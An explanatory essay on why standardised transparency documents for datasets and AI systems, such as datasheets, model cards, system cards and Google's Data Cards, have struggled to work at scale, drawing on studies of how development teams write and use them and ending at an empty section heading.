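# Why standardised transparency methods for datasets and AI systems have struggled to work at scale

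## Documents that describe datasets and AI systems, and who is meant to use them

In a transparency document, the makers of a dataset, model or AI system describe it for other people in a structured form. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, patient records or web pages, from which a computer learns. A model is the product of that learning, a long list of numbers used to turn an input into a prediction, a picture or a passage of text. An AI system is one or more models plus the software, rules and staff around them. Since 2018, researchers, companies and governments have proposed dozens of standard formats for these documents, such as datasheets, model cards and system cards. Designing the formats has proved much easier than getting people to fill them in, keep the documents up to date and read them.

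### Why inspection is not enough

In an invented example, a company sells hospitals a tool that reads a patient's chart and estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company trained the tool on records from two large teaching hospitals in a single city. An engineer who opens the data file finds ages, blood pressures and laboratory values. She will not find the farm workers and small-town pensioners whom neither hospital treated, because the file only has rows for the hospitals' patients. Opening the model helps even less, because it contains only numbers. She could test the tool on new patients, but only if she has their records and already suspects which group it will fail.

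Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) uses that result to argue that flaws in a dataset spread through a system, as the effects of a faulty capacitor spread through a circuit. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) adds that such errors came to light only after release, when the people they hurt reported them.

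### The main kinds of document

Gebru and colleagues circulated their first draft of the datasheet in March 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet for a dataset is a set of questions and answers about why and how it was made, what it contains and how others should use it. One question is whether the data are a representative sample of some larger set, for example in geographic coverage. An honest answer would reveal that the data came from the two city hospitals. The questions are meant to help the dataset's creators as much as the datasheet's readers. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all of them before collecting any data, and oppose automating the answers because creators would then not have to think about them.

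The same year, Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* proposed a narrower document, the data statement, for collections of speech and writing. It describes whose language the collection contains and who labelled it. Its first question is which texts the curators included and with what goals. Surveys of two conferences in the field found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied. In those papers, it always appeared to be English. If the sepsis tool also used nurses' notes, a data statement would record, for example, how many of the nurses wrote in a second language.

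A factsheet covers a finished AI service, which may combine several models. *FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018), models it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer vouches for its own product based on its own tests. One of the paper's sample questions is whether the performance figures can be verified. In the opening part of the template, suppliers may answer "Proprietary".

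A model card is a short document, one to two pages in the original proposal, that gives a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, drew on warning labels for food and toys when designing the part about uses to avoid. They want test results broken down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex. They also ask whether the developers had a general or a specific task in mind, such as recognising plants worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest. They ask for much less about training data, and acknowledge in their template that this section "may not be possible to provide in practice". The sepsis tool could therefore have a complete model card that doesn't mention the two hospitals.

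Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype system card for how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta reasoned that the same image classifier does different things in a filter for harmful content and in a recommender, so a card for the classifier alone leaves out most of what matters to users. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) frame a system card as addressing how the components interact and what data the system uses. At the hospital, that would include who gets the alert when a patient's score is high.

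The meaning of "system card" has since changed. The term now usually refers to a developer's long report on a new release, most of which covers safety tests. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Less than one page covers the training data, which it describes as a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Companies also use different names for these documents. Google mostly uses "model card", and Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes, which *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on system cards, treats like system cards.

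A data card is a structured summary of a dataset, less detailed than a datasheet. Google later used the capitalised name, Data Cards, for its own format, which Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson designed for a mixed readership (*Data Cards*, 2022).

### One fact, four readers

The life cycle of an AI system runs from collecting data through training, release and use to retirement. Developers, the organisations that build a dataset, model or system (EU law calls them providers), do most of the work up to release. Deployers, such as hospitals, employers or ministries, then use the system. Regulators usually get involved around release and again after something has gone wrong. Members of the public supply data and are affected by the results. With a medical system, for example, some patients supply the records and others, possibly in another country, are affected by the predictions.

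The person who signed the data agreement with the two city hospitals knows where the records came from, but may have left the company by the time a buyer asks. Pushkarna and colleagues therefore want authors to write the document while they build the dataset. Arnold and colleagues also point out that a company building a service from other firms' components can complete its factsheet only if those suppliers provide theirs.

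Different readers need the same fact about the sepsis tool's training data in different forms. The engineer needs it in machine-readable form, with fixed fields that software can search, compare and check: a code for each hospital, the dates, the number of records from each, and which records were dropped. She can then look for a skew and correct it. A buyer at a rural hospital needs a plain warning, rather than codes, that the company has never tested the tool outside city teaching hospitals. Ideally, the warning would appear next to error rates for patients like hers and the equivalent statement for a competing product. The regulator needs a dated statement from someone accountable for it, with the data agreements behind it in case of doubt. When the tool affects his care, the patient needs a sentence or two telling him that it learned from patients at big city hospitals, that it may be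 less reliable for him, and whom he can ask about it.

These versions can conflict. Details that help the engineer may identify patients, and Bender and Friedman raise the same risk for small groups of speakers. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommends describing each system at several levels of depth and giving some material to government in confidence. Developers have begun to do a little of this. For instance, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra is a short list of what the company considers most important about the launch.

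### What a working standard demands

Documents are standardised if they give comparable answers to the same question, which a shared template does not guarantee. NTIA found that developers often cite the paper by Mitchell and colleagues but publish very different things. Meta's card for its language model LLaMA listed the share of training data from each source, including 67% from one filtered web collection and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For Llama 2, released months later, Meta disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". Readers therefore cannot use these disclosures to compare the two models' training data.

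The inventors of the formats are partly responsible for the inconsistency between documents. Gebru and colleagues call their questions neither complete nor prescriptive and expect each organisation to change them. Mitchell and colleagues allow authors to tailor the sections, and Arnold and colleagues think a single comprehensive list is probably infeasible. They have good reasons, since a collection of medical images raises different questions from a collection of film reviews. But every local change makes the documents somewhat harder to compare, which is a problem for a buyer choosing between two sepsis tools.

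At scale, thousands of people write these documents. They have never met the inventors of the formats, and most have other work to do. Pushkarna and colleagues report that producing a one-off card is fairly easy, but that keeping cards comparable as an organisation produces more of them is harder.

Keeping a document up to date over a long period requires someone with paid time to do it. Arnold and colleagues call for a new version of the factsheet whenever the service changes, with the old versions preserved. Meta conceded in 2022 that its systems change constantly and offered time stamps as a possible remedy, which would at least let readers see how old a card is. Even when the product doesn't change, its documentation may need correcting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had a list of corrections added two days after release, including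 corrections to figures that named the wrong model. Anthropic has staff to do this work, but a university group whose grant has ended usually does not.

### How many formats there are

*The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches* (Micheli, Hupont and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most systematic count. The researchers started with six influential papers, including those on datasheets, data statements, factsheets and model cards. They gathered 2,237 works that had cited any of the six by October 2022 or were cited by them. They shortlisted 87 of these and identified 36 distinct approaches. Three or four approaches appeared each year from 2018 to 2020, and 11 to 14 each year in 2021 and 2022.

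Eighteen of the 36 cover data only, 4 cover models only and 14 cover both. Fifteen are questionnaires and another 15 are information sheets; the rest are checklists or modular displays. The intended readers are more telling:

| Intended reader | Approaches, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 32 |
| Auditors | 15 |
| Data governance officers | 14 |
| Users of AI systems | 13 |
| Authorities and regulators | 12 |
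| People whose data the system uses or whom it affects | 6 |
| Society at large | 6 |

In the hospital case, then, the engineer can choose from many formats, but very few are meant for the patient. Micheli and colleagues also find that the formats fall short of European policy in three ways. Few help people share and reuse data. Most cover only the data and the model, leaving out the rest of the system, such as human oversight and the setting in which the system is used. None suits the very large ranking and recommendation systems of online platforms.

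The count depends on the six starting papers and leaves out work on machine-readable formats. It also covers only proposals and their stated audiences, so regulators may not have read any of the 12 approaches aimed at them.

Raji and Yang (2019), in *ABOUT ML*, described templates ranging from one page to more than ten, with no agreement on which practices work best. They launched a project to consolidate them at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. They also noted that nobody had recorded what people affected by AI systems wanted to see in the documents. New proposals have continued to appear. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adds security questions to the datasheet, and *Knowledge Cards* (2026) introduces another card. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends the 2018 datasheet for every training dataset.

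### Four explanations for limited success

Pushkarna and colleagues wrote in 2022 that attempts at standardised and sustainable transparency "often meet limited success". They blamed the differing goals, workflows and backgrounds of the people and organisations with an interest in the system. They make this claim in their introduction and support it with citations to earlier work, so it is closer to an informed diagnosis than a measurement. The example of the sepsis tool makes it easy to believe, though. If the diagnosis is right, documents should work better when authors write for one kind of reader at a time.

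A simpler explanation is that the people who write the documentation lack the time or the information. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creating a datasheet will always take time. They also note that many datasets are scraped from websites, and that their creators have no way to learn who the people in them are. If so, better tools and paid time for documentation would help, while a legal duty to disclose would mostly produce the answer "unknown".

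Companies may also benefit from withholding information, because a datasheet can expose its owner to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the form. If legal and commercial risks are why documents lack detail, the gaps would be concentrated where disclosure is riskiest, above all in training data, and even the best-staffed companies would leave them.

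The remaining possibility is that nobody checks the documents. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Arnold and colleagues worry that suppliers who choose their own tests will pick ones that make their products look good, yet they proposed a voluntary document and had suppliers do the testing. If the lack of checking is the main problem, even compulsory documents will stay vague until somebody with authority starts rejecting them.

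These four explanations can all be true at once, and they are hard to tell apart from outside. NTIA also complains that it is hard to tell obfuscation from ignorance in the published cards. Suppose the sepsis tool's card reads "diverse clinical sources" instead of naming the two hospitals. The author may have thought no reader would care about the names. The company may have bought the records from a broker who never disclosed them, or its lawyers may have removed the names. Or the author may have written the first phrase that came to mind, knowing that nobody would query it. The rural buyer can't tell from the card which of these happened.

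## Google's Data Cards: one document for many kinds of reader

Google designed Data Cards so that readers as different as the sepsis tool's engineer and its rural buyer could use the same document. Pushkarna and colleagues developed the format at Google over 24 months and recorded in some detail what went wrong.

### Two years of drafts

The researchers worked with 12 Google teams, each of four to more than 20 people, to write 22 cards for datasets of images, text, tables, video and audio. They showed drafts to nine outsiders from fields such as law, policy, product design and academia, who wrote comments on printed copies. People across the project's studies complained that transparency documents were themselves opaque, because the language was dense and technical and their writers assumed that readers already knew the field. With the focus group's help, the researchers settled on a working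 definition of transparency as a plain-language explanation of what something is, what it does and why.

The researchers then merged recurring questions into a template with 31 themes, including funding, original sources, labelling and known skews. To find out which themes mattered most, they surveyed 191 Google employees using MaxDiff, a method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important items from short lists. Priorities varied with the type of data and the respondent's job. This supports the idea that different readers need different things, but the researchers did not publish the ranking, so outsiders can't see how large the differences were.

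A three-day study brought together 30 experts from 16 teams who created, used or reviewed datasets. None could name an exemplary piece of documentation, though they quickly named bad ones. The researchers concluded that people needed explicit criteria for judging a document separately from the dataset it describes. The experts may also have had very little good documentation to learn from.

### Producers, agents and users

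Pushkarna and colleagues first had a broad audience in mind, then divided it into three groups. Producers make the dataset and its card. They tended to imagine a single kind of reader, an expert much like themselves, but few readers were like that. Agents read the card and have some power over how they or others use the data. They include engineers and product managers, as well as policy experts, lawyers and investigative journalists, even if they never open the dataset. Users are the people who use the resulting products, and they may also supply data.

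In the hospital example, the engineer, the buyer and the regulator are agents, and the patient is a user. The preprint restricts Data Cards to agents with access to technical expertise, while the published version only suggests this limit. In both versions, the researchers argue that users need controls and very different explanations inside the product, and should get separate documents designed for them.

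This makes the card easier to design, but it leaves out the patient, whom most other formats also neglect. The condition about expertise also matters, because a small rural hospital may have nobody who can explain a card to its buyer, whereas a large teaching hospital has data specialists.

Agents still differ a great deal, so the researchers designed the card as a boundary object, something several groups can use without agreeing on its meaning. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989, in a study of amateurs and professionals at a zoology museum in Berkeley. If the sepsis card names the two city hospitals, for example, the engineer, the buyer and the regulator can each use that fact to make a decision without learning the others' vocabulary.

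### From questions to a finished card

Pushkarna and colleagues set four objectives:

- Cards should be consistent enough for readers to compare datasets of different kinds.
- They should be comprehensive, which requires authors to write them while building the dataset and to give each question to the person who knows the answer.
- They should be intelligible to the least expert reader and offer more depth to others. Otherwise, whoever understands the dataset best ends up making the decisions.
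- They should be open about uncertainty, so that a reader can tell whether a company is withholding a fact or never knew it.

The template only partly meets the last objective. In the version on Google Research's Labs page, the list of data collection methods includes "Unknown" and "To be determined", but has no box for information the company has chosen to withhold.

A card consists of blocks, each with a title, a question and a space for the answer. Blocks on the same theme form a row and become more detailed from left to right. Card authors write the questions at three levels, which the researchers call telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. The researchers' example is sensitive information about people. The answers below are invented for the sepsis data.

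| Level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Which sensitive attributes does the dataset contain? | Age, geography |
| Periscope | Did the team collect each one on purpose, or can others infer it? | Age on purpose; geography can be inferred from hospital codes |
| Microscope | Why does the dataset include them, and how might this affect its use? | Both hospitals are in one city, so the tool may work less well for rural patients |

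Telescopes are mostly tick-boxes, so software can use them to search a large collection of cards. Software can also fill in many periscopes, such as counts and averages. People have to answer the microscopes, because these concern decisions and assumptions that can't be worked out from the data.

When the template doesn't cover a topic, authors can use a framework called OFTEn to work out what to ask. The name stands for five stages: origins, factuals (the dataset's measurable properties), transformations, experience (what happens when people use the data) and "n=1" (a single example). They draw a grid with a row for each stage and columns for who, what, when, where, why and how.

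The paper applies the grid to consent, which draws out much more detail than a single question about whether people had consented. The team asks who set the terms (origins), how many records came with consent (factuals), and who keeps track of consent and when people can revoke it (transformations). The experience row covers which uses the terms allow and when the team must ask people again. The team supplies a sample consent form for the last row.

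Finally, someone has to judge the answers. At first, two reviewers who didn't know the dataset read each card, but their comments were too speculative for the people writing the cards to act on. The researchers therefore collected 98 concepts that colleagues used to assess datasets and documentation, set aside 21 about usability and user experience, and grouped the rest into five dimensions: accountability, usefulness, quality, consequences of use, and risks with recommendations.

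Reviewers now graded a card on each dimension, from "Poor" to "Outstanding", and had to give evidence and a next step. One graded a card's usefulness "Average" because it was hard to tell which uses suited the dataset, and asked for more examples. Several reviewers felt more confident in their assessments. But the grades mostly measure how well a card serves its readers, and a reviewer who hasn't examined the data may give a high grade to a clear, well-argued card that is wrong. The researchers also used OFTEn to check cards against datasets, but didn't report how many errors this caught.

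### A card for photographs of people

One of the paper's two case studies concerns a dataset of photographs in which annotators drew a box around each person and recorded the person's perceived gender and age range. The research team wanted others to use it to test whether programs that detect people work equally well for everyone. But the same labels could also help someone build a gender classifier, which the team considered an unsafe use. Internal reviewers checking the project against Google's AI principles recommended a Data Card. The team wrote it over a few days, after preparing the dataset, largely by gathering facts scattered across several documents.

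The team reported in the card that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable and asked how annotators had chosen the label. Small boxes turned out to be much of the reason, since 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the picture. The team added a custom section on box sizes. According to the finished card, which Pushkarna and colleagues reproduce, 48.5% of the boxes with neither label known were that small, compared with 17.2% of the boxes with both labels known. Anyone planning to test a program on distant people would need to know this.

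The card also corrects the dataset size given in the paper. Pushkarna and colleagues report 100,000 boxes over 30,000 images, but the card lists 454,331 boxes over 100,000 images. The paper's figures roughly match the number of boxes the team added to an earlier collection and the number of images that received them.

The evidence from readers is weaker. The team had no access to the people who would use the dataset, but a review after the launch found that some considered the card useful and wanted templates for their own work. Pushkarna and colleagues call their evidence "qualitative and anecdotal", and did not test whether cards help people make better decisions.

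### Tailored or comparable

The section on box sizes made this card more informative, but few other cards will have one. In the preprint, Pushkarna and colleagues acknowledge that changing individual fields fragmented the template and lost its original intent, and they cite this case. The published version omits that sentence. Even the two cards chosen as case studies have different structures. The card for photographs has five pages with sections nested by importance, while the card for a translation dataset has three pages and treats all its blocks as equally important. Gebru and colleagues accept that tailoring may mean documenting less, and give Google's data cards as an example.

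The researchers first tried to write one template for every dataset, but concluded that no single template could describe them all adequately. People filling in a template deleted questions that didn't fit their dataset or answered "N/A". They also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of the answer, so readers can't tell whether a question was irrelevant or its answer was unknown.

Pushkarna and colleagues observed more than 18 producers and interviewed ten to check what they had seen. Producers tended to copy a finished card for a similar dataset rather than start from the blank template. Copying saved effort but spread mistakes from one card to the next. Producers also reworded some questions and deleted others, which nobody could recover, and adding later improvements to the copies took a lot of work. If the sepsis company copied its card for a pneumonia tool, it could easily carry over a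 statement about consent that didn't apply to the new records.

The researchers propose standardising how authors develop questions while letting the questions vary. Telescopes stay the same across many datasets, and authors break each new theme down into questions at different levels of detail. OFTEn helps them find gaps, and reviewers use the same five dimensions to grade very different cards.

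This solves only part of the problem. The researchers say telescopes are the easiest questions to answer but have relatively low value, while microscopes are the hardest and helped both card authors and readers assess risks. This means the questions that make cards easiest to compare are also the least informative. The rural buyer could search for every dataset with geographic information, but she would have to read a paragraph in each card to learn whether it included farm workers. The researchers leave the problem open, calling for a more principled way to adapt templates and suggesting that agreed content standards could encourage adoption across the industry.

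They also propose showing different readers different views of the same fields. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) does this for AI test results, with one shared body of data and several display modes. This should help serve different readers, provided that everyone who supplies data means the same thing by each field. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which scored developers' documentation of their models, found that field definitions were still inconsistent.

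### The work of keeping cards

Both case-study teams left the card until the end, which made it feel like much more work. The translation team needed about 20 hours for the documentation alone. Writing the card also led the team to rethink parts of the dataset's design, which improved the dataset but delayed it. Google Research's *User Guide* estimates a few hours to fill in a template, but warns that reviews and extra analyses can make the process take much longer. It advises authors to revisit the card about every six months. The blank template takes up 30 of the published paper's 51 pages.

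Authors found it harder to write cards for old versions of a dataset, often because people had forgotten the details. Authors also wanted more automation, which the Google Docs templates didn't allow, but readers strongly opposed automating answers that contained assumptions or reasons.

Pushkarna and colleagues found that, across organisations, the long-term prospects of cards depended on how evenly people shared knowledge of the data, whether the organisation rewarded them for writing and updating cards, whether its software was ready, and how well different groups communicated. Most of this fits the explanation that card writers lack time or facts. The list doesn't include legal or commercial reasons for withholding information, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because Google funded the work and its legal department took part in approving the manuscript.

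### How far the cards spread

There is little public evidence that Data Cards became a common standard, even at Google. In November 2022, *The Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna and Zaldivar, 2022) introduced a free toolkit of 33 activities, such as voting on which themes a card should cover, to help teams design, fill in and check their own cards. By then, fifteen Google teams had used the templates and the project had produced "over twenty" cards, about as many as the paper published that June had reported. That earlier paper also mentions employees who made cards voluntarily after coming across finished ones, but gives no number.

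Pushkarna and Zaldivar describe two uses at Google. A data operations team customised a template and used it from a research team's first request until it handed over the dataset, so the documentation grew along with the data, as intended. A group working on health data used the activities to rule out typical questions, identify unusual ones and adapt its existing records. Both groups seem to have benefited, but each ended up with its own version.

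Other Google researchers kept using the older datasheet format. *PaLI* (2022), which introduced a model for images and text three months after the Data Cards paper came out, documents its web-based training dataset this way. Google Research's guide *Telemetry at Scale* advises organisations to count abandoned cards and to track an "edit ratio" between the number of cards and the number of changes to the template. These figures would show whether the design works at scale, but the guide gives none for Google's own cards.

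The clearest outside adopter is GEM, a benchmark for programs that generate text, which requires documentation for every dataset. Its organisers already had a template, described in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021). According to *GEMv2* (2022), they revised it with the help of the Playbook. But the two projects were connected through Sebastian Gehrmann, lead author of the paper that introduced GEM, whom Pushkarna and colleagues thank for his guidance.

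The US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center announced in 2021 that it had adopted data cards and begun developing a process for them. Its announcement, *Enabling AI with Data Cards*, doesn't mention Google. The centre also intended its cards to record a model's performance and biases, which Google's format leaves mainly to model cards. The announcement describes plans and expected benefits but doesn't give the number of cards completed.

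Data Cards are also missing from a list of formats that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, encouraged researchers writing dataset papers to use. The list includes datasheets, data statements and nutrition labels for datasets, according to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025).

The name "data card" has spread further than Google's format. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), it refers to a different and much shorter list of questions. Researchers still cite Google's design. *MetaGAI* (2026) presents it as the dataset counterpart of model cards, and *CroissantMiner* (2026) includes it in a survey of documentation formats and concludes that their adoption "remains limited".

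Google's own work on the Playbook appears to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, dates the last change to its public repository to 31 May 2024. The repository was still open in early July 2025 but had been archived by 11 August, so nobody can add to it. On the project's front page, *Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Nanas, 2021) describes the toolkit as "being actively developed" and invites readers to submit their own cards.

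## Datasheets and model cards in the daily work of development teams

Pushkarna and colleagues worked alongside the Google teams that wrote the first Data Cards. Teams elsewhere usually have only the blank form. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at IBM, Microsoft and the Partnership on AI studied how people use such forms. Their studies are small, but the same few problems appear in all of them.

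### Fifty-one questions in a Word document

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 people in four teams at one large technology company to answer the 51 datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with. The researchers interviewed everyone before and after, for 23 hours in total, and analysed 11 completed datasheets.

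The participants liked the idea of datasheets. One team had already found a promising dataset useless because nobody had recorded where it came from, and had begun writing short datasheets of its own. Others expected datasheets to help new colleagues and preserve knowledge when people left.

Most participants, though, answered the first part of a question and ignored the request for details. Asked whether older versions of the dataset would remain available, and how, many wrote only "Yes". Five said there was no task for which their dataset should not be used. Participants mainly wanted to learn from a datasheet whether company policy allowed them to use the data. Most didn't connect the questions with possible harm to people until an interviewer prompted them, in some cases more than once.

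The question about future uses caused the most resistance. It asks whether anything about the data or its collection could later lead to unfair treatment or other harm. One participant said they "cannot predict the future", and others found the question too broad. These objections were reasonable, because someone who builds a dataset for other teams often doesn't know how those teams will use it.

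The exercise was harder than normal use should be, because the researchers sent all the questions at once in a 15-page document and left out the guidance on when to answer each one. Ten of the 14 participants also chose datasets that grow continuously, which datasheets were not designed for. Heger and colleagues therefore warn against treating the study as an evaluation of datasheets. But late documentation is fairly common in practice, as Google's two case-study teams showed.

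### Facts scattered across people and time

Some datasheet questions have answers that the person filling in the form can't find. One question is whether anyone told the people in the dataset about its collection and, if so, in what exact words. Suppose a data scientist at the sepsis company has to answer it. She got the file from the colleague who negotiated with the two hospitals and has since left. The hospitals gave patients admission forms, but the wording may have changed several times over the years that the records cover, and she has no record of it on her computer.

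She could write to both hospitals and wait, enter "unknown", or enter "yes" on the assumption that hospitals follow the law. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study typically didn't ask for help when they didn't know an answer, so she probably won't write to the hospitals.

Chang and Custis (2022) report similar cases in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*. They interviewed 24 practitioners at AI platform companies, big technology firms and consultancies in 11 countries. One practitioner had to go from person to person to find out a single fact about one feature (an input to a model). Another, who worked with clients' data, said that sometimes "the client doesn't know the information". At larger organisations, knowledge of a model often disappeared when its owner changed teams or left.

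Development teams can lose track of facts about their models even when no one has left. Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019), in *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, asked nine developers at IBM to write factsheets for their own models, using a sample with 39 questions. For one factsheet, reconstructing how a data scientist had transformed the training data took several hours over two days, even though the original table had only 1,000 rows and 25 columns and the data scientist was still available to help. The answer eventually turned up in an old code file.

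IBM's researchers then cut the form to ten questions and met six of the developers for an hour each. The developers appreciated the shorter form but still found the task difficult and slow, so length was only part of the problem. They also left out things that seemed obvious to them. Most assumed that bias wouldn't be an issue, even where further questions showed that it might be, and marked the question about it "not applicable". A buyer who reads that answer on the sepsis tool's factsheet may well think that somebody has checked for bias.

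The developers also struggled to guess what readers would need, since a factsheet might go to a testing team or to a regulator. Hind and colleagues found two exceptions, in human resources and financial services. In the human resources case, a group of business units reviewed the staff retention and salary models every year, so the factsheet's author knew who would read it. This fits the explanation that documents fail because readers differ, although two cases are limited evidence.

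### Who does the work and who benefits

The people who know a model best have the least need for a document about it. One of Chang and Custis's interviewees, who led documentation at a large organisation, described the attitude of people who write model cards: if the facts are in my head, "why do I have to take the time to write it?" The document benefits new colleagues, other teams and customers. Engineers said that documentation didn't count towards their performance reviews or promotions. A participant in the study by Heger and colleagues complained that "nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork".

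Organisations often have the same incentives as their engineers. The chief technology officer of a start-up told Chang and Custis that the board would rather pay for another data scientist than for a risk manager. Some clients told their consultants not to prioritise documentation. Typical teams may document less than these interviews suggest, because Chang and Custis recruited only people whose work already involved documentation.

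Some omissions also appear to be deliberate. IBM's developers worried about recording facts that would reflect badly on their data or testing, and several said some details might be proprietary. Chang and Custis likewise found that organisations hesitated to reveal how their models worked. Interviews like these probably understate the problem, because engineers may not know what their employer's lawyers would remove.

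Each update requires the same work again. One of Chang and Custis's interviewees described a model that had changed many times within a few months and whose documentation became hard to update after its owner left the company. Partly for this reason, several of the data scientists whom Heger and colleagues interviewed trusted the code more than any document. Colleagues with questions would glance at the team's wiki and then ask for a meeting. This works reasonably well inside a company, but the rural hospital's buyer can't read the code or talk to the person who wrote it.

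### Reminders, rules and a shared standard

Chang and Custis collected the methods that interviewees used to get documentation written. Some organisations refused to review a product for launch without it. Others made it a project deliverable or put it on the team's task list, and one engineer said finishing his tasks was "itself a reward". Many people kept rough notes as they worked and tidied them up at the end of each stage. This last method seems especially promising because people record facts before they forget them. But the study relies on what interviewees said worked, and didn't measure whether the documents improved.

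*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (Bhat and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations that identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting models into use. Bhat and colleagues tried nudging data scientists, or steering them with well-timed prompts. Their tool, DocML, works inside the computational notebook, a file that combines code, results and comments. It helps data scientists write the main sections of a model card and encourages them to consider the card's topics while they are still developing the model.

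*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reports that, in a laboratory study, practitioners who documented their models within their usual tools made fewer errors and noted more ethical concerns than those who had to use a separate tool. Participants also added technical details after the researchers had told them not to, which suggests that they found the standard form too rigid. A laboratory session can't show whether people would still follow documentation prompts after six months of working to deadlines.

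IBM's follow-up, *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020), has organisations work out what their readers and authors need before they settle on a template. It sets out seven steps, each with questions for the people involved. This should help authors who don't know their readers, but the resulting factsheets are harder to compare.

Through its ABOUT ML project, the Partnership on AI aimed to produce guidance that many organisations could share. Raji and Yang describe a steering committee of 30 experts from companies, non-profits and universities. The committee approved drafts by "rough consensus", as some internet standards bodies do. The project also planned panels with the University of Washington to hear from people who are affected by technology policy but seldom consulted about it.

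By the end of 2019, the project had run into obstacles that arise before anyone fills in a form. It still lacked a consolidated set of questions, a shared view of what makes a system transparent, and a fair process for deciding who gets a say. Nobody had studied in enough depth which institutional structures were holding companies back. There were also concerns about security, intellectual property and the need to customise documents.

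The project offered recommendations instead of a rigid list of requirements. This probably made it easier for competitors to take part, but it left each team to adapt the recommendations itself. Nearly three years later, Chang and Custis, who both worked at the Partnership, still described the project as an effort to consolidate existing formats. Only 9 of their 24 interviewees used a public template, and those 9 adapted it to their own organisation.

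### What the studies support

Winecoff and Bogen, of the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies, eight of them from papers that also proposed a format. Most of the formats had received little testing. For 26, somebody had filled in the form for a real or hypothetical example, and four had no test of any kind. Six came with laboratory studies. Only Google's Data Cards came with a study of practitioners in their everyday work.

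The review identifies four ways in which documentation might improve governance, meaning how organisations oversee their AI systems and manage the risks. The evidence for them is uneven:

| How documentation might help | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| It informs people who later use the data or model | Practitioners say it helps them choose suitable data, but in one study many non-technical readers couldn't identify a model's basic purpose |
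| It helps different teams work together | It helped some teams discuss how to label attributes such as gender, but many readers only skim a document before asking for a meeting |
| It makes people think about harm and act on it | Readers with a datasheet were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted, but struggled to turn them into concrete plans |
| It improves development and oversight generally | Mostly arguments and practitioners' opinions, with little direct evidence of better outcomes |

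The finding about ethical concerns comes from an experiment by Karen Boyd. It is stronger evidence than most because it compared people with and without a datasheet. People without one often recognised similar problems once the researcher asked. Boyd wrote the datasheet herself, and her careful document may have helped more than a hurried one from a product team would.

Noticing a problem may not be enough to fix it. Winecoff and Bogen cite an ethnographic study of a company whose staff recognised that identity is complicated. The company still had them sort people into mutually exclusive racial categories, largely because of business demands. In a more encouraging study of Wikipedia communities, people made better-informed decisions about a system's design when they treated documentation as a joint discussion of values and trade-offs.

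The review's discussion of incentives and lack of time relies heavily on the interviews by Heger, Chang, Hind and their colleagues, so it adds less independent support than the number of studies suggests.

Winecoff and Bogen also describe five trade-offs. The first is between customised and standard forms. Standard fields make documents comparable and can automatically trigger a review when someone enters an answer that indicates a risk, but they may miss risks that the form's designers didn't foresee.

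An organisation must also choose between one document for all readers and separate documents for different groups. When researchers developed a format for health data, machine-learning experts cared most about what the dataset contained, whereas health experts wanted to know about the diagnoses and how the data were collected. Separate documents would suit both groups, but would mean more work for authors who already have little reason to write even one.

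Detailed documentation also takes a lot of time. People using one thorough format needed two to three hours per dataset, not counting the time spent finding the facts. For a company with 500 datasets, that is roughly eight months of full-time work for one person. Readers may not make use of the detail. One said they would "lose patience after 30-40 seconds" if they had to search hard for something.

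Interactive documents let readers try a model or expand the parts they need. This helps non-technical people understand the model, but the documents can overwhelm readers and need engineers to maintain them. Automating documentation saves time and keeps facts current, but it removes the occasion to think about them. Winecoff and Bogen warn that busy staff may automate their answers anyway, with no one accountable for the result.

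### Letting language models write the draft

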